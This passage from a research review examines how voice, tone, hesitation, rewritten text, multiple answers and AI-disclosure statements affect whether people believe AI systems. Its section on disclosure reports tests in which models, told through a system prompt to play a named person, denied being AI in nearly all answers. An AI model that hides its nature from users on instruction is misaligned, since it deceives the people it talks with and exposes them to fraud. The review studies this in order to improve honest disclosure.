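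A voice assistant's style may also matter. The New Jersey Institute of Technology describes a study in which voice assistants gave people misinformation about vaccines. Of the unvaccinated participants whose assistant had a personality like their own, 50% said afterwards that they would get vaccinated, compared with only about 28% of the other unvaccinated participants, judging from the reported figures. One of the researchers suggests that people listen more carefully to an assistant that resembles them and so notice that it is trying to persuade them. The study had only 108 unvaccinated participants, and the result is about what they said they would do. Still, if a more relatable voice simply made people believe more, one would expect the opposite result.

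When Anderl and colleagues asked how trustworthy each source was in general, people rated online encyclopedias above both voice assistants and chatbots, even though they had just found the agents' answers more credible than the encyclopedia's. Similarly, Cohn and colleagues' participants thought answers were more accurate when they were read aloud, but didn't rate the system as more trustworthy. Asking people whether they trust a system is evidently a poor way to measure how much they believe its answers.

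An experiment could fairly easily combine the two designs by showing everyone the answers on a screen, reading them aloud to half the participants, and including some wrong answers. If the people who heard the voice believed more of the wrong answers, the difficulty of rereading speech couldn't be the reason. No one seems to have run such an experiment with a live voice model yet. Anderl and colleagues' participants only watched and listened, and Cohn and colleagues' participants could not ask their own questions. In a live conversation, people can interrupt, ask for a source or say that an answer sounds wrong, which might help them catch errors. But they might also get more used to treating the system as a person.

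### Does a voice persuade by sounding human?

Research on advertising has compared speech with text more often, although it usually measures people's opinions of a product or brand rather than of the system's abilities. Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, had 212 people interact with an agent that recommended a camera. Some used text, some heard a standard synthetic voice, and some heard a voice whose prosody took account of what the user already knew, as a person's does when they stress the part of a sentence that is new to the listener.

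People liked the brand more after hearing the adjusted voice than after reading text. A mediation analysis linked this to the agent seeming more human and its advice more personal. The result fits Schroeder and Epley's view that prosody makes a speaker seem to be thinking. It also suggests that earlier comparisons of speech with text may have had conflicting results partly because some of the synthetic voices weren't good enough.

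Text did better than voice in two experiments. *Is voice really persuasive?* reports a preregistered experiment in which 450 people used a text assistant or one of two voice assistants and found the text assistant more human-like. In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo had 180 people imagine getting a recommendation from an assistant, and text on a screen persuaded them most.

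So a voice doesn't always make a system seem more human than text does, as Anderl and colleagues' results for ChatGPT and Alexa also suggest. Good writing can seem very human, while a mediocre voice may only remind people that they are dealing with a machine.

### Warm chatbots and competent ones

A chatbot's tone is also a cue, and researchers can now vary it in live conversations by changing the model's instructions. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people, mostly of student age, typed to a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. Each person had 18 exchanges about biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships.

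For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth (friendliness) and competence, in every combination. For the other 57, they varied affective empathy (sharing someone's feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding what someone thinks and feels) in the same way. People rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges. The table shows how much the average rating rose from the minimal to the maximal version.

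| What the researchers varied | Human-likeness | Perceived competence | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Competence | Not significant | 2.97 | 2.31 | 3.02 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human. The competent version seemed far more capable than the incompetent one but not significantly more human, which is a problem for the idea that systems seem capable because they seem human. People trusted the chatbot mainly when it was competent, and warmth had a much smaller effect.

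Warmth raised perceived competence a little, by 0.40 points. Tone may not explain all of that increase, because the model wrote a new reply each time, and the warm replies could also have been longer or more helpful than the cold ones. Nearly all of the gain came between minimal and medium warmth, and the "minimal" version was presumably rather curt. Making an already friendly chatbot friendlier had no significant effect on how competent it seemed.

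Affective empathy shows most clearly that a chatbot can seem more human without seeming more capable. When a chatbot seemed to share people's feelings, they found it more human but not more competent, trustworthy or useful. Cognitive empathy raised those ratings too, perhaps because a chatbot that works out what someone is worried about can give them better advice. If so, cognitive empathy is partly a real ability, and people were right to give the chatbot credit for it.

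The topic of conversation had a similar effect to affective empathy. Among people who talked to the versions that varied in warmth and competence, those who discussed relationships or lifestyle rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 4.09 on average, compared with 3.32 for those who discussed biology or history. Ratings of competence and trust did not differ significantly. Kadambi and colleagues did not check how many of the replies were correct, so it is unclear whether people's trust was too high on any of these topics.

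## Proposals for keeping the impression in line with the ability

Researchers who think people expect too much of talking machines have suggested giving the machines less human voices, adding signs of doubt, rewriting their text and making them identify themselves as AI. Hardly anyone has measured whether any of these remedies makes people's expectations more accurate, which we would need to know to judge them.

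### A voice to match the weakest part

*Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?* (Moore, 2016) begins with a problem called the "habitability gap". A phone line that only understands "yes" and "no" can't do much, but callers know what to say. As a system accepts more kinds of request, it becomes more useful, until people can no longer tell what it will and won't understand and it becomes much harder to use.

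Moore compares this to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. He thinks conflicting cues cause both problems. A voice assistant that sounds like a person but responds like a machine confuses the user. He proposes matching the whole design to the component that works least well, so "a speech-enabled robot should have a robot voice".

Moore (2019), in *A 'Canny' Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces*, proposes matching a device's voice to its body and abilities. The device's size would determine how long its vocal tract seemed, its material would determine the timbre, and how much it could understand would determine how complex its sentences were. A small plastic speaker that could follow only simple requests would have a small, plasticky voice and speak in simple sentences.

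Both are position papers and offer little evidence. The 2019 paper states that human-like voices encourage users to overestimate a device, but cites no experiment for this. The 2016 paper supports the robotic voice with a single study from 1992, which Moore co-wrote. It also cites a survey in which 46% of people had tried an assistant like Siri once and given up. Their main reasons were inaccuracy and a lack of privacy. A robotic voice would fix neither, though people who expected less might have tolerated more mistakes.

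Cowan and colleagues' listening test supports part of the argument because listeners rated the robotic voice lower, but it can't show whether the lower ratings were more accurate.

Moore admits that his conclusion is unpopular. Becker and colleagues cite research in which people preferred speech systems that sounded like themselves, and they point out that human-likeness can help build rapport in areas such as healthcare and education. It also attracts people to voice assistants. Others argue that the voice doesn't matter much because users will get used to it. Moore replies that this takes sustained exposure, while people's first few encounters affect whether they keep using the system.

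A more serious problem is that a robotic voice can also create false expectations, because some people expect machines to be especially reliable. The voice might lead them to expect a system to converse less well but get more facts right. Both changes would make their expectations less accurate for a language model that converses well but sometimes invents things.

A single voice also can't represent abilities that vary so much. The same system may handle one caller's request easily but mishear another caller's accent, and ChatGPT's voice mode may answer one question itself and pass the next to a much stronger model. A voice matched to the weakest of these abilities would make the system seem less capable than it is at other tasks.

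Current voice modes hold sustained, general conversations with people, so Moore now looks wrong to have suggested that machines might never do this because they have too little in common with people. But he also pointed out that people talk successfully with young children, non-native speakers and even dogs by adjusting how they speak as they find out what works. This suggests that a system should keep showing people how well it is coping, which a fixed voice can't do.

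### Letting the voice hesitate

Becker and colleagues agree that voice assistants give a false impression, but they want to keep natural voices and argue that the current ones aren't natural enough. Real speakers say "um", stretch words and restart sentences, and by one estimate this affects about 6% of words in conversation. Someone who asks for directions and hears "um, left, I think, after the church?" knows to ask again further on. Synthetic voices usually lack such signs, so users interpret "an absence of incompetence markers as an absence of incompetence".

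The researchers therefore propose that systems "embrace their incompetence". A voice could use fillers and pauses, and text could use words like "might" or questions like "isn't it?". These signals would be subtle enough not to get in the way, and the researchers don't suggest that companies stop trying to reduce errors.

They cite earlier experiments on these signals:

- Székely and others (2017) found that hesitations could make a synthetic voice sound uncertain.
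- Lai (2010) found that words like "well" and "right" conveyed uncertainty more strongly than tone did.
- Lasarcyk and others (2013) found that words and tone together conveyed it more strongly still, and that adding these cues didn't make the voice seem less natural.

So listeners can recognise doubt in a synthetic voice, but these findings don't show whether they then think the system is less capable or become more likely to check its answers.

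A newer study, *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (Chen, Pell and Jiang, 2025), shows how closely a doubtful tone is tied to trust. Forty Chinese listeners rated 320 recordings of short statements about geography and trivia. Half the recordings were human speech and half were AI clones of the same speakers, and each statement came in a confident and a doubtful tone. The table shows how much each seven-point rating rose when a recording sounded one standard deviation more confident.

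| Rating | Human voices | AI clones |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Naturalness | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Human-likeness | 0.28 | 0.77 |

Sounding confident affected trustworthiness about as much for the clones as for the humans. But clones that sounded doubtful sounded noticeably less natural and less human, which doesn't fit the earlier finding that sounding doubtful doesn't make a voice less natural.

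Chen and colleagues describe these as effects of confident speech, but their analysis used each listener's rating of how confident a recording sounded, not the tone the speaker was trying to produce. A listener who liked a voice might have rated it highly on everything. Listeners also didn't rate competence or have to decide whether to believe a statement.

Even if expressing doubt lowers people's trust, it is useful only when the assistant expresses it before answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant gets 80 out of 100 questions right and hesitates before 20 of its answers. If it hesitates at random, about four of those 20 answers will be wrong, so a user who checks only the hesitant answers will catch about four of the 20 mistakes. If 15 of the hesitations come before wrong answers, the same amount of checking will catch 15. Users might still rate both versions as equally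 competent on a questionnaire.

Many voice agents aren't built to say "um" when an answer is uncertain, because the component that reads the answers aloud has no information about which ones are uncertain. The language model that writes the answers would have to mark them, which would require a good estimate of when it was likely to be wrong.

Hesitation may not lower people's opinion of a system. If the results of Jacka and colleagues' picture-naming game are typical, fillers such as "um" could protect a system's reputation rather than bring it in line with the system's ability.

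The evidence is better for stating doubt in words. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Kim and others (2024) in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People did better because they relied less on the system, which supports Becker and colleagues' general idea. But the answers were written, so we don't know whether a doubtful tone of voice would have the same benefit.

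Becker and colleagues also want systems to express embarrassment, for example through laughter. This seems harder to justify. Users learn something about an answer from "I'm not sure", but an embarrassed laugh adds only the suggestion that the system has feelings, which is likely to give people a less accurate picture of the machine.

### Making text less human-like

Some researchers would instead remove human-like features from text. To identify ways of doing this, Cheng and colleagues took nine types of change from earlier papers, then asked 350 people in the United States to highlight whatever seemed human-like in replies from language models and rewrite the replies to sound less so. The final list had 28 types of change, 15 of which came only from the participants.

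The table shows some of the rewrites. The last column gives a judgement on whether users learn anything more about the system's limits from the new wording.

| Type of change | Before | After | More about its limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound more mechanical | "I'm ready!" | "Prepared for input." | No |
| Remove a personal opinion | "My favorite movie is" | "An iconic movie is" | No |
| Refer to how the system works | "I don't remember" | "I have insufficient data about that incident" | A little |
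| State a limitation | "I voted for" | "AI systems cannot vote" | Yes |

The first two changes only remove a human-like cue. The last two also give the user information, so if they made expectations more accurate, that might be because of the information rather than because the text seems less human.

Participants produced these rewrites and the researchers sorted them into types, but nobody tested whether they worked. Of the 11 earlier papers that had proposed changes to a system's output, only five had tested whether the changes made it seem less human. Even a successful test of that kind wouldn't show that people had a more accurate idea of what the system could do.

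Some of the changes could make the problem worse. One reply about popular pets read "Maybe corgi? Probably Chihuahua". Participants thought that expressing doubt about facts was human-like, so their rewrite simply stated that these were very popular breeds in the UK. The rewrite sounds more like a machine, but also more certain. Kim and others' results suggest that removing this kind of doubt would lead people to accept more wrong answers.

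Participants sometimes added doubt too, mainly to opinions. For example, adding "It may be true that" makes the claim that Taylor Swift is the most influential artist of our time seem less like a personal view. Cheng and colleagues point out that participants added and removed doubt for the same purpose, to make the text seem more objective. Objective-sounding text isn't necessarily more accurate, though.

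Participants also saw mistakes as human-like, and corrected spelling, grammar and facts to make the text seem more like a machine's. The researchers connect this to automation bias, the tendency to expect machines not to make mistakes. If people think errors are human, a system that seems less human may also seem less error-prone.

On the other hand, an impersonal format might help people notice errors, as the encyclopedia entries in Anderl and colleagues' experiments may have done.

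The language people identify as human-like may also differ from the language that influences them. Participants almost always picked out the word "I", yet Cohn and colleagues found that replacing it with "the system" made no difference to how human a system seemed. People asked to look for human-like phrases will notice things they would normally read past. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that language can affect people without their noticing, and such effects would be missing from the list.

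### Ten answers instead of one

A chatbot usually gives one answer, as a person would. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently the next time. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested whether showing people several answers would make them see the model as less human and trust it more appropriately.

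Nineteen people, nearly all graduate students at one university, each considered one of four questions. They saw three displays in varying orders: a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in matching colours. After each display, they rated their workload, their trust in the system and how human-like it seemed. The type of display did not significantly affect any of these ratings.

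This is weak evidence that the idea doesn't work. Only four or five people saw each question, and most participants were in computer science programmes. They also already had little tendency to see machines as human, so the display had little to reduce.

Judging by the interviews, another reason the average ratings didn't change is that people interpreted the same display in opposite ways. One person who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who saw varied answers about who invented the lightbulb, thought the model was "really knowledgeable", whether or not all of its facts were true. Two people thought variation made the model seem more human, and one of them pointed out that a person asked the same question ten times would also give different answers.

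Agreement between the answers raised trust. One participant said that if the main answer was always the same, they "wouldn't even check Google". Such trust is reasonable if the model's mistakes are random, but a model can also make the same mistake every time.

The logic puzzle shows the danger. It asks which of three girls has an older brother. Keira is the oldest in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers that the paper reproduces begin by naming Keira, so anyone who went with the most common opening would get the puzzle wrong. The other two begin with Clarissa, and two of the eight contradict themselves and end up with Clarissa.

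Swoopes and colleagues warn that the wrong answer could appear more often than the right one. Even so, seeing all ten answers at least gave users a reason to work out the puzzle for themselves, while someone who saw only one would probably have seen a confident mistake. The next step would be to count how many people reach the right answer after each display, since the trust ratings don't measure this.

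The approach would be hard to use in a voice assistant, because few people would want to listen to ten answers. But the system could compare several answers itself and mention any disagreement aloud. A hesitant tone would then reflect actual disagreement between the answers, although the comparison would miss mistakes that the model makes consistently.

### Saying that it is an AI

The most familiar proposal is to tell people that they are talking to a machine. A label can do this in a chat window but not on a phone call, and the company running the system may not want callers to know. In *Disclosure by Design* (2026), Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues therefore argue that developers should build disclosure into the model itself, so that it answers truthfully whenever someone directly asks whether it is an AI.

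One proposal would allow role-play until someone asks whether the system is human. A companion chatbot could say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because that is a question about a role, but it would have to admit to being an AI if asked "Are you a human?". A universal safe phrase, such as "AI alert", was considered but rejected because many people wouldn't know it, and anyone who wanted to disable it would know exactly what to target.

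The researchers asked six existing models about their identity in 20 ways. They also varied the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before the conversation starts. Each model gave 7,000 text answers, and vague ones counted as failures to disclose.

| Instructions to the model | How often the text models said they were AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Nearly always for most models, but much less often for Hume's EVI |
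| Play a named person, such as Jane, aged 20 | Less than half the time for most models |
| Play that person and never break character | Less often still |
| Play that person and never admit to being an AI | Less than 1.5% of the time for every model |

The researchers then added the instruction "Always disclose you are AI when asked." Models that had also been told to hide that they were AI still disclosed it less than 25% of the time. A company that wants its phone agent to pass for a person could therefore arrange this with a one-sentence instruction, at least with these models.

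Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, also answered questions by voice. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while EVI's results were mixed. Each test was a single question and answer in English. Several of the models are now old, so newer ones may behave differently. Gausen and colleagues suggest remedies such as rewarding honest answers during training and filtering out false ones, but they didn't test these.

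Disclosure on request also helps only people who think to ask. Someone who hears what sounds like a relative begging for ransom money is unlikely to ask whether the voice is an AI.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly are told they are dealing with an AI. They must be told by the time of the first interaction, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this duty. Because a flat, robotic voice may make it obvious that a system is an AI, the duty matters most for human-like systems. Gausen and colleagues complain that the Act gives little guidance on what reliable disclosure should look like in a live conversation.

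Disclosure has clear benefits even if it doesn't correct people's view of a system's abilities. It can help protect people from fraud, and it lets them decide what to tell a machine. It may also stop them from assuming the speaker has a person's authority or responsibility, such as the power to approve an unusual refund.

But listeners learn very little about what a system can do from hearing "I am an AI." The statement is true of both GPT-5 and GPT-realtime, despite the large gap between them on Lin and colleagues' mathematics problems. Someone who knew that GPT-realtime was an AI might still expect it to be good at mathematics, perhaps because it was an AI.

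Cowan and colleagues' study showed that knowing a speaker is a machine does not cancel the effect of its voice. Shi and colleagues' experiment with "Jessie (bot)" suggests that a written label may do little either.

A more useful disclosure would describe the system's abilities. A phone agent could say that it can change a delivery date but can't cancel an order, and a voice mode could tell users when an answer came from the weaker of two models. People seem to respond to statements like these. In Branigan and colleagues' picture-naming game, they responded to a start-up screen that presented the program as "basic", even though it worked just as well as the "advanced" one. A statement about ability has to be true, so companies would need to update it whenever they changed the model behind the voice.
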